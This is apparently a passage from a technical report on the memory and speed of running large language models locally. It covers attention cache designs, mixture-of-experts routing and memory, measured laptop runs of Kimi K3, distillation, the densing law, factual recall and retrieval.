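Changing the design of attention saves far more. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 96 attention heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head. The table applies the cache formula, at 16 bits per number, to a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the longest that K3 accepts.

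| Attention design | Cache for one conversation |
|---|---|
| A key and a value for every head, in all 93 layers | 4.8 TB |
| Latent attention in all 93 layers | 100 GB |
| Latent attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 (K3's design) | 26 GB, plus a small fixed amount |

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer (512 numbers in K3), and the model reconstructs the keys and values from it. Linear attention keeps a running summary that doesn't grow with the text. With both, K3 needs about a fifth of the cache that Llama 3 8B would need for a text of that length, although it has 350 times as many parameters. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash needs even less cache, under 1 GB.

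The fixed summary has a drawback for agents. A conventional cache has a separate entry for each token, so software can keep the entries for the unchanged beginning of a text and recompute only the rest. A summary mixes all the tokens together, so software has to save copies of it at chosen points. Moonshot AI wrote new code for this, according to the cloud company Hyperstack's guide *Kimi K3*.

MiniMax M3 instead uses sparse attention, in which most layers read only selected blocks of 128 tokens. SGLang reports that this keeps the work needed to produce each token roughly constant as the text grows. Long texts are processed faster, but the cache still occupies memory because the model may need any of the blocks later.

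Agent software can also shorten the text itself by replacing older parts with a summary, which developers call compaction. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 91.2 with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full million. An agent could do similar tasks with less than a third of the cache and no measurable loss. Compaction may work less well for tasks that depend on exact details from much earlier, such as long programming sessions.

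## Mixture-of-experts models and memory

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use roughly 3 to 10% of their parameters for each token but have to store all of them. Thousands of users share the stored parameters in a data center, but a laptop has to hold them all in memory for one person or read most of them slowly from disk. Hobbyists have run Kimi K3 from disk on a 64 GB MacBook Pro at about 0.6 tokens per second. Mixtures of experts are more useful on consumer devices when they have 16 to 80 billion parameters. At that size, they run from ordinary memory many times faster than conventional models with the same number of parameters.

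### How a model picks its experts

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small network called a router. For each token, the router scores every expert in the layer. The software runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The selection repeats in the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

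In Kimi K3, 92 of the 93 layers work this way. According to SGLang, each of them selects 16 of 896 routed experts and also runs two shared experts. One token therefore passes through 1,472 of the model's 82,432 routed experts. The dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, are enough to work out how many parameters those experts hold. Each expert works on a compressed version of the token that is 3,584 numbers long, has 3,072 internal units, and consists of three matrices of that size:

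**parameters per expert = 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million**

**all routed experts = 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion**

**routed experts used per token = 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion**

Of Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, 55 billion belong to the trunk, the parts of the model that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts. Adding the trunk to the routed experts gives 2.78 trillion parameters, which matches the model's total.

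The arithmetic for each token depends on the 104 billion active parameters, while the memory footprint depends on all 2.78 trillion. Compression lowers the footprint but doesn't remove this gap. Unsloth publishes compressed versions of open models, and its guide *Kimi K3* lists 610 GB of memory for the smallest version of this model. Unsloth labels that version 1-bit, but 610 GB is nearly 1.8 bits per parameter.

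### The active share since 2023

The share of parameters that a model uses for each token fell steeply until mid-2025 and has shown no clear trend since.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
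| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion (output) | 2.9% |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |

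Mixture-of-experts models existed before those in the table. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Google's GShard of 2020, which had more than 600 billion parameters and sent each token to two experts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are much less sparse than most of their contemporaries. Raschka lists Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion total parameters, of which 55 billion (10%) are active.

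Moonshot AI says that it scaled up sparsity in Kimi K3, and K3 does use a smaller share of its routed experts per token than Kimi K2 (16 of 896, or 1.8%, compared with 8 of 384, or 2.1%). But K3 uses a larger share of its total parameters per token, because that share also includes the trunk, and K3's trunk alone has more parameters than K2 uses for a whole token. K3 therefore reads about three times as much memory per token as K2, which slows it down on any device that keeps the model in slow memory.

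### Why developers add experts

Adding experts can increase a model's parameter count without increasing the number of operations per token, an advantage described in *LatentMoE* (2026). South Korea's A.X K2 has 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version, but its active parameter count stayed at 33 billion, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report*. For GLM-5, Z.ai raised the number of experts from 160 to 256 and made each one somewhat larger, which doubled the total parameter count but raised the active count by only a quarter. Raschka attributes much of GLM-5's improvement over GLM-4.7 to the larger total, though he also credits changes in training.

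Compressing the input to each expert saves more. Kimi K3 represents a token with 7,168 numbers, and its routed experts work on half that many. At full width, each expert would need 66 million parameters instead of 33 million, so the developer could run only half as many experts with the same computation per token. freeCodeCamp traces the design through four steps, from Mixtral's few full-size experts to DeepSeek's smaller and shared ones, then to compressed inputs, and finally to K3, which adds mechanisms for numerical stability and for balancing the work across 896 experts. If the router sent most tokens to a few experts early in training, the rest would have little data to learn from.

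A low active parameter count does not seem to hurt performance much, at least on the tasks that developers now emphasise. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters that ranked first or second among open-weight models on most of its agentic and coding tests, although all but one of its competitors used more parameters per token. The model did worse on expert-level science, and on a test of factual accuracy it was far behind Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. This would be expected if the total count governs how many facts a model can store. However, the results come from the model's own developers, and comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

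The survey notes that designs with a million very small experts are attractive in theory, but that the time spent finding and loading them still limits their use in industry. Raschka points out that Arcee AI chose coarser experts for its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large because they run faster on servers.

### What a server does with the idle experts

A laptop that runs Kimi K3 for one person uses 1.8% of the routed experts for each token, while the other 98% occupy memory and do nothing. On a server that processes many users' tokens together, different tokens need different experts. If each token picked its experts at random, the share in use at a given moment would be:

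**share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − 16 ÷ 896)^(tokens processed together)**

A batch of 16 tokens uses 25% of the routed experts, a batch of 64 uses 68%, and a batch of 256 uses 99%. Beyond that, the server reads almost no extra weights for each additional user. At 4 bits, the routed experts take up about 1,360 GB. A server that reads all of them once for a thousand tokens reads 1.4 GB per token, compared with 24 GB for a person running the model alone.

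Tokens from the same text share experts more often than chance would predict. In its developers' tests, WASTE, a program for running Kimi models from disk, made 2.35 times fewer reads when it processed 16 tokens of a prompt together. Random choices among K3's experts would have reduced reads by a factor of only 1.14. A single user gets this saving while the model reads the prompt, but not while it writes, because it then produces one token at a time. Speculative decoding could recover some of the saving.

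### Reading experts from slower memory

Sparsity also makes a mixture-of-experts model better suited to consumer devices than a conventional model of the same size, because each token needs only a few experts and the rest can stay in slower memory or on disk until the router picks them. The speed limit from the first section still applies, but with active parameters in place of total ones. The table assumes 4-bit weights, a disk that delivers 7 GB per second, and system memory that delivers 100 GB per second, which a good recent PC can reach.

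| Model | Read per token | From system memory | From disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 8 GB | 12.5 tokens per second | 1.1 seconds per token |
| Kimi K2 | 16 GB | 6.1 tokens per second | 2.3 seconds per token |
| Amazon Ergo | 28 GB | 3.6 tokens per second | 3.9 seconds per token |
| Kimi K3 | 52 GB | 1.9 tokens per second | 7.4 seconds per token |
| Conventional model with 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,400 GB | 0.07 tokens per second | 200 seconds per token |

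These figures are too pessimistic for a machine with some fast memory, because they are based on reading the trunk from slow memory too. Every token needs the trunk, so it makes sense to keep it on the graphics card or in main memory and fetch only the routed experts from slow memory. For Kimi K3, that cuts reads from slow memory from 52 GB per token to about 24 GB, and the wait on a 7 GB per second disk from 7.4 seconds to 3.5. The trunk takes up 28 GB at 4 bits, which would just fit on a 32 GB gaming card but not in a typical 16 GB laptop.

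### Measured runs

The best-documented run of a model this large on a laptop used a program called WASTE. Its developers, who work with Marco Bambini, described the run in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. WASTE keeps the trunk in memory, stores the routed experts on the laptop's internal drive at 3 bits per parameter, and loads only the experts each token needs. On a 64 GB MacBook Pro, it ran the full Kimi K3 at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second and needed at least 29 GB of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens.

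The developers' measurements agree well with the formula. At 3 bits, the 49 billion parameters of routed experts take 18.2 GB per token (the developers report 17 GB, apparently in binary units, which are 7% larger). The laptop's drive delivers 12.78 GB per second, so reading should take 1.4 seconds. The developers found that reading took 53.5% of the roughly three seconds spent on each token, or 1.6 seconds. This result depends on the drive being internal. *The WASTE inference engine* (Bambini) reports that the main bottleneck of an external drive was the USB connection in its enclosure, with a measured speed of only 0.94 GB per second.

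Bambini's team has since renamed the program, and the page for the new version, *WARP*, lists about 0.6 tokens per second for Kimi K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro. The table compares these results with others that hobbyists have posted. The two workstation runs are less certain because they come from short summaries of users' posts, 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* and *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, reported the Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 runs.

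| Model | Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 3 bits | 64 GB MacBook Pro, WASTE | 0.33 | 4.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 64 GB MacBook Pro, WARP | 0.6 | 2.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | Threadripper workstation | 0.23 | 6 hours |
| Kimi K3, 2 bits | PC with 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s | 4 | 21 minutes |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | Apple M4 Max with 128 GB | 1.7 | 49 minutes |
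| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | iPhone | 0.6 | 2.3 hours |

The only run of Kimi K3 that approaches reading speed used 768 GB of system memory, in a machine that counts as a consumer device only because a private person can buy the parts. That much memory costs about $11,700 at the average contract price for DRAM in late 2026, before any retail margin.

Reading a long prompt is also slow. A machine-written review of WASTE's code, which a user posted in the same discussion, gives a speed of 0.47 tokens per second for this stage. At that rate, an agent would need nearly 12 hours to read 20,000 tokens of code before it wrote anything. Kimi K3 also always reasons before it answers, and the reasoning counts towards its output. At 0.6 tokens per second, a laptop produces about 17,000 tokens in eight hours, which is enough for one hard question but too little for most agentic work.

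Somewhat smaller models are more practical. A forum comment by KolmogorovComp quotes a guide saying that a version of Kimi K2.5 compressed to 1.8 bits runs on one 24 GB graphics card if the experts sit in about 256 GB of system memory. The guide's estimate of about 10 tokens per second is within what the formula allows, since 32 billion parameters at 1.8 bits take 7 GB, which gives a ceiling of 14 tokens per second at 100 GB per second. These figures don't measure how much quality the model loses at such low precision.

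### Reducing the reads

Software can keep recently used experts in spare memory in case the next token needs them again. Whether this works depends on the size of the cache. WASTE's documentation, as a user quotes it, gives these results for Kimi K3 on the 64 GB laptop:

| Memory for recent experts | Experts found in memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GB | 0% | 0.31 |
| 17 GB | 13% | 0.32 |
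| 23 GB | 27% | 0.11–0.14 |
| 29 GB | 37% | 0.04 |

One token's experts take up 17 GB in the developers' units. A cache smaller than that is useless, because experts from later layers push out the ones the next token could have reused before it reaches their layer. With a larger cache, more of the experts a token needs are already in memory, but on this laptop it left too little memory for everything else. The operating system then moved part of the cache to disk, and the program ran several times slower. With 128 GB, the developers say, the program makes room for three tokens' worth of experts.

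Reuse also becomes rarer as developers divide models into more, smaller experts. In Kimi-Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, a third of the experts used for one token were used again for the next. The developers expect a lower share in K3.

A second approach is to predict which experts a token will need and start loading them early. Normally, a layer's router can choose experts only after the previous layer has finished, so reading from disk and computing take turns. Predicting the choice from an earlier stage of the calculation lets them overlap. In WASTE's measurements, reading takes 53.5% of the time and everything else 46.5%, so even a perfect predictor would only cut the time per token to 53.5% of what it was, raising the speed from 0.33 to 0.62 tokens per second. A wrong guess slows the program down by making it read an expert it doesn't need.

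Neither method changes how much a model has to store. One way to reduce that is to train a model so that a single task needs only some of its experts. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, reports that the research institute Ai2 has built such a model, EMO, and that Ai2 claims nearly full performance with an eighth of the experts. If the same were true of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, the experts for one task would take up about 65 GB instead of 520 GB. That would fit on a high-memory desktop but not on a gaming card. The results come from Ai2's own tests, and the method may not scale to that size.

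Developers can also move some of a model's parameters into a lookup table. The table has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the software reads only the current token's row. In a model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and 32 layers that each look up 256 numbers per token, the table holds about 2 billion parameters and takes up 1 GB at 4 bits, but each token needs only 8,192 of them, or 4 KB. Even a slow disk can read that almost instantly, so the table doesn't need to be in fast memory. Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones, stores some of its parameters this way. In early 2026, researchers at DeepSeek proposed a larger version called Engram, whose rows correspond to short sequences of tokens instead of single ones.

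A lookup table uses only the words themselves, so it returns the same row for "bank" in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and the rest of the model has to work out which meaning applies. Tables are therefore better suited to fixed knowledge, such as what a particular name refers to, than to anything that depends on reasoning about the text. They can shrink the part of a model that must sit in fast memory, but the part that does the reasoning must stay there.

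### Small models for one graphics card or a laptop

Small mixture-of-experts models suit devices with plenty of ordinary memory but little fast memory, such as most PCs. The table again assumes 4-bit weights and 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The figures for Trinity and Qwen3-Coder-Next come from Raschka, and those for Instella-MoE from AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE*. The last row shows a conventional model similar in size to those in the middle rows.

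| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 3 GB | 200 tokens per second |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 8 GB | 71 tokens per second |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 13 GB | 67 tokens per second |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 13 GB | 50 tokens per second |
| Kimi-Linear | 48 billion | 3 billion | 24 GB | 67 tokens per second |
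| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 40 GB | 67 tokens per second |
| Gemma 4 31B (conventional) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 16 GB | 6 tokens per second |

Gemma 4 31B runs too slowly from main memory for comfortable use, so it needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of VRAM, which few gaming PCs have. Gemma 4 26B can run from 32 GB of main memory, which more than a third of the PCs in Steam's survey have. An 8 GB graphics card, the most common size, still helps because it can hold the trunk while the experts stay in main memory.

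A 16 GB laptop with about 11 GB free can hold Instella-MoE and a modest key-value cache, but Trinity Mini is too large. Running part of the model from disk is more realistic for models of this size than for a trillion-parameter model. WASTE's developers ran Kimi-Linear at 8.9 tokens per second within 8 GB of memory, although its compressed weights take up 19 GB. That is about as fast as a person reads, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would take more than nine minutes.

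Qwen3-Coder-Next shows what a model with few active parameters can do on a larger consumer machine. Raschka found that it needs 51 GB of memory on his computer, more than the weights alone, so it requires a laptop or desktop with 64 GB. In the coding benchmark results published with its release, it did better than DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 with a small fraction of their parameters, though its developers specialised it for coding.

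High-memory desktops gain the most from mixture-of-experts models. A conventional model with around 200 billion parameters would run at under 3 tokens per second on NVIDIA's DGX Spark. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash has 196 billion parameters but uses 11 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 98 GB of the Spark's 128 GB of memory, and it can generate at most about 50 tokens per second.

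For a given amount of memory, a conventional model is probably still more capable than a mixture of experts, because it applies all of its parameters to every token. Someone with a 32 GB gaming card, which could run Gemma 4 31B at more than 100 tokens per second, gains little from a sparse model of the same size. Mixtures of experts let many ordinary PCs with enough main memory, and not only the few with a top graphics card, run a model of 20 to 80 billion parameters at a useful speed. They don't reduce the memory each parameter takes up, so a capability can reach a phone or a 16 GB laptop only if the number of parameters it requires falls.

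## Distillation and capability per parameter

The number of parameters needed for a given skill has been falling fast, while the number needed to store obscure facts has hardly changed. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about every 3.3 months, a model with half the parameters can match the best scores on five common tests. Li, who used obscure factual questions to estimate the size of closed models, found that recent open models answer about as many of them correctly as models of the same size from 2023. A small model can look up some of the facts it cannot store, and it can gain skills through distillation, in which a developer trains it on a larger model's outputs.

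### Learning from a larger model

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary training it reads existing text, and the training software raises the probability of the token that actually follows. In distillation a large model, the teacher, supplies the material, and a smaller one, the student, learns from it. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to copy the teacher's probabilities at each position:

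**loss = sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)]**

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and everything else 4%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is 0.23, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Ordinary text would show the student only the word Canberra, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the wrong answers are, so the student learns more from each token.

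Developers who can use the teacher only through a paid service usually cannot see all these probabilities, but they can still train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text.

DeepSeek used this simpler method in January 2025. It had trained R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, to reason at length before answering. It then used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to fine-tune six smaller open Qwen and Llama models. The table gives DeepSeek's own results for R1 and five of the students. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 test competition mathematics, and AIME is much harder. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

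| Model | Parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 94.5% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
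| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

Mathematical reasoning transferred best. The 32-billion-parameter student has about 1/21 of R1's parameters, yet it scored only 3 points below R1 on MATH-500 and 7 below on AIME. It scored about 9 points below R1 on both the science questions and programming. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH-500 problems, but its programming score was only a quarter of R1's, and its GPQA score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the small differences in AIME scores between the three largest students mean little.

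Some of the students' ability came from their starting models, which already had considerable knowledge of mathematics and science. To measure the teacher's contribution, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without one, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the student of the same size scored 72.6%. DeepSeek published the students on the same day as R1, and the 32-billion-parameter student takes 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A distilled skill can therefore reach a gaming card as soon as a developer releases the student.

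By 2026 distillation had become a source of conflict between companies. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That figure, which comes from Anthropic alone, is about 20 times the number of examples used to train the models distilled from R1. The three companies' main models are far too large for consumer devices, so the exchanges would have been more useful for catching up with a closed competitor than for shrinking a model.

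Li's comparison of wrong answers, which he used to tell whether successive versions share weights, can also help detect distillation from outside, since a student model may inherit its teacher's errors along with its skills. For pairs of models from different companies, the typical share of identical answers among the questions both got wrong is zero. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 paired with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model or Qwen Max, the share is 36% to 50%, which Li considers consistent with training on the outputs of several teachers.

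For Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model, and GPT-5 Pro, the share is 32%, but that is only seven of the 22 wrong answers they had in common. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies and doesn't treat this one as proof. Sturb and LawrenceC, who reran his code, add that the model that graded the answers seems to favour Claude's wordy style, which could distort comparisons between companies.

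### Capability density

Distillation explains how a developer can move a skill into a smaller model, but not how many parameters the skill needs. For that, Xiao and colleagues define capability density:

**capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

A model's effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same test score. Finding that number takes several steps. Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models of 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, each on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve to their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the correct answers:

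**loss = a × parameters^(−α) + b × training tokens^(−β)**

Most of these models are too small to do better than guessing on the tests, so their results can't be used to relate loss to scores. To find that relation, the researchers used better-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family, with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off at chance and near the maximum score. They could then take any model's score, find the corresponding loss, and calculate how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

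MiniCPM-3 4B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. The Llama 1 models of February 2023 have densities below 0.1, so one with 65 billion parameters performs like a reference model with fewer than 6.5 billion.

Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open base models, meaning models that have not yet had any training for conversation. They used MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). They then fitted a line to the highest density reached by each date:

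**ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days since the release of Llama 1 + constant**

This is the densing law. Dividing ln 2 by 0.0073 gives a doubling time of 95 days, or 3.1 months. The headline figure of 3.3 months matches the rounded slope of 0.007, and Li uses 3.5 months. At these rates, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 to 14 each year.

MiniCPM 2.4B, released in February 2024, has 35% as many parameters as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, but matched or beat it. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in capability per parameter to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens.

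Compression raised density in only one of the five models that Xiao and colleagues compared with the larger ones they came from. Developers had made three of the five by cutting down and distilling Llama 3.1 8B, and two by distilling Gemma 2 27B. Only Gemma 2 9B became denser. The other four lost more capability than their smaller size would justify, possibly because their developers trained them too little after compression. The comparison predates R1 and covers only base models, so it does not show whether distilling long reasoning raises density. Results from the models distilled from R1 suggest that it does for mathematics.

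### How far to trust the densing law

The fitted line explains over 90% of the variation in the highest density, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The highest density is a record, which can only rise or stay level, and a straight line fits most rising records fairly well. The pace also depends on the period. On MMLU alone, the slope was 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a doubling time of 4.7 months. The fit includes no data from after 2024.

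The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers know these five benchmarks well, and test questions or close copies of them end up in training data. Xiao and colleagues excluded models with conversational training partly for this reason, but they concede that many developers now mix similar material into earlier training. A small model tuned to the tests would have a high density without being as capable at other tasks.

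The reference models are another weakness. The largest has 0.8 billion parameters, so rating a model as equivalent to 12 billion extrapolates the size curve fifteenfold. The researchers trained them on the training data of MiniCPM-3 4B, one of the two densest models they report, and several of the researchers work for ModelBest, which develops MiniCPM. Benjamin and Lawrence consider the law "very suspect" because of the tiny in-house reference models, missing controls and statistical choices that they think inflate its significance, but they have not published a full analysis.

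Density might also rise simply because developers spend more computation on training small models. In the loss formula, more training tokens shrink the second term, but the first depends only on the number of parameters, so this source of progress eventually runs out. Developers who rely on it may also lose part of the memory saving, since models with more training data per parameter degrade more when rounded to low precision. For someone with 8 GB of memory, a denser model that needs 6 bits per parameter is no better than an equally capable one with 1.5 times the parameters at 4 bits.

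### Skills shrink, stored facts do not

Li tested whether the densing law holds for factual recall. He fitted his models' scores, from 0 to 1, to their size and release date together:

**score = constant + slope × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + monthly gain × months**

Suppose the number of parameters needed to know a given set of facts halved every 3.5 months. With Li's slope of 0.149 per tenfold increase in size, a model of fixed size would then improve by 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5, or 0.0129 a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.0013 a month (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is about a tenth of the predicted gain and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

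By the same formula, with a gain of 0.0013 a month, the model size needed to recall a given share of the facts halves in about 35 months. It halves in 14 months at the upper end of the interval and doesn't shrink at the lower end.

This result has held up better than Li's size estimates for closed models. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis on an earlier version of the data, allowing for differences between companies and between model families, leaving out versions that reason before answering, and changing the scoring rule. The monthly gain stayed within 0.004 of zero, which means a halving time of at least 11 months. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which they think was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. The objection is mostly fair. Xiao and colleagues did test knowledge with MMLU, but its questions come from subjects that textbooks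 cover widely, so most of those facts appear many times in training data.

Li's explanation is that skills, unlike facts, can be compressed. A method for solving equations works on any number of equations, and better training can find a more compact version of it. But a model has to store a museum's opening year outright. If there are about 500 plausible years, that takes 9 bits, or roughly two to five parameters.

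If this explanation is right, scores at a fixed model size should improve faster on tests that rely more on reasoning. Li checked this using scores developers published for their own models.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 points |
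| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |

The order matches the prediction, but other explanations would produce a similar order. Developers compete on GPQA and have strong reason to train for it, while few would train a model on obscure facts such as the opening dates of small museums. Many of the newer models also reason at length before answering, which helps far more with science problems than with recalling dates. The SimpleQA figure, the only independent check on factual recall, comes from just ten models.

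Reasoning provides a further test because it adds computation without adding parameters. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

The earlier comparison, in which Gemma 2 27B slightly outscored GPT-4, shows how large the difference can be. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of Li's questions. His fitted line implies that an open model would typically need about 620 billion parameters to match that score, and predicts about 47% for a model of Gemma's size. A user who judged the two by conversation might consider them equals until asking about something obscure.

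A small model could still hold specialist knowledge under Li's result. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters could in principle store nearly 900 million nine-bit facts if it stored nothing else. Which facts it learns depends largely on how often they appear in its training data. Across 78 of Li's questions about places and institutions, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with how often people viewed the corresponding English Wikipedia page. A developer could repeat the facts of one field many times in training, and a small model would probably learn them at the expense of others. The amount of general knowledge that fits in a given number of parameters has not improved.

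### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to remember a fact if its software can find the fact and add it to the prompt, which is called retrieval. Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts. On questions about these facts, models with retrieval outperformed much larger models without it. On well-known subjects, models without retrieval remained competitive.

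Retrieval nearly closed the gap between a large and a small model on OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%. In March 2025, OpenAI reported 90% and 88% for versions of the two models with web search. SimpleQA is well suited to retrieval because its questions are short and each has a single published answer. Web search also sends the user's questions to an outside company, which can record or refuse them.

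A local database avoids this and requires little memory. English Wikipedia splits into about 21 million 100-word passages, or roughly 13 GB of text. To find the right passage, software commonly turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With 768 one-byte numbers per passage, this index takes another 16 GB. Both can stay on disk, since a question needs only a few passages. Ten passages add about 1,300 tokens to the prompt, which enlarges the 16-bit key-value cache of Llama 3 8B by 0.17 GB.

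Databases are less reliable for obscure facts, which are the ones a small model most needs to look up. Li checked Wikidata against other web sources and found that the founding years of institutions were right about 95% of the time, but the headquarters of companies only 25%, often because the company had moved. These percentages are rough because he made only about 120 checks in all. Shared names also cause errors. Benjamin and Lawrence found that 45 of Li's 557 Wikidata questions referred to something that shares its name with at least two other entries, so a search by name could easily return the wrong one.

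Retrieval also works only if the model can identify what to search for. This is easy when the question contains the search terms, as when someone asks what year a university opened. In an open-ended task, the model has to identify which facts it lacks, and it is unlikely to search for a technique that its training didn't cover. Neither SimpleQA nor Li's questions test this, so an 88% score doesn't show that a small model matches a large one on long tasks.

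### Other estimates of progress

Prices have fallen even faster than density has risen. Xiao and colleagues report that the price of output at least as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024, halving about every 2.6 months. Models shrank more slowly than prices fell, because cheaper hardware, better serving software and competition between companies also lowered prices.

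AIMultiple, a consultancy, found slower progress. It tracked 99 models released between February 2023 and October 2026 and divided their test scores by the resources they use (active parameters, training computation and price). The resulting index rose from 100 in 2023 to 1,468 in 2026, doubling about every 9 months.

Much of that rise comes from a change of tests. The index grew by 362% in 2025, when AIMultiple switched from standard benchmarks to advanced ones. On the standard benchmarks, the yearly average rose only 48%, from 23.5 to 34.7. With that figure for 2025 and AIMultiple's own growth rates for the other years, the index would have reached about 470 in 2026, doubling every 16 months. Both versions of the index mix price with size and use active rather than total parameters, so they give little direct information about memory.

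Research on training efficiency asks how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that this fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A later estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also reflects improvements made after the main phase of training, had a median of about tenfold, with individual values from 2 to 400. Training computation is related to model size as follows:

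**training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

As the training computation needed for a given capability falls, model size falls at the same rate if developers keep the number of training tokens fixed, but only by the square root if they reduce tokens in proportion to size. If computation falls threefold each year, size halves about every 8 months with fixed tokens and every 15 months with reduced tokens. If it falls tenfold, size halves about every 4 or 7 months, respectively. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which suggests that the faster, fixed-token figures are closer to current practice.

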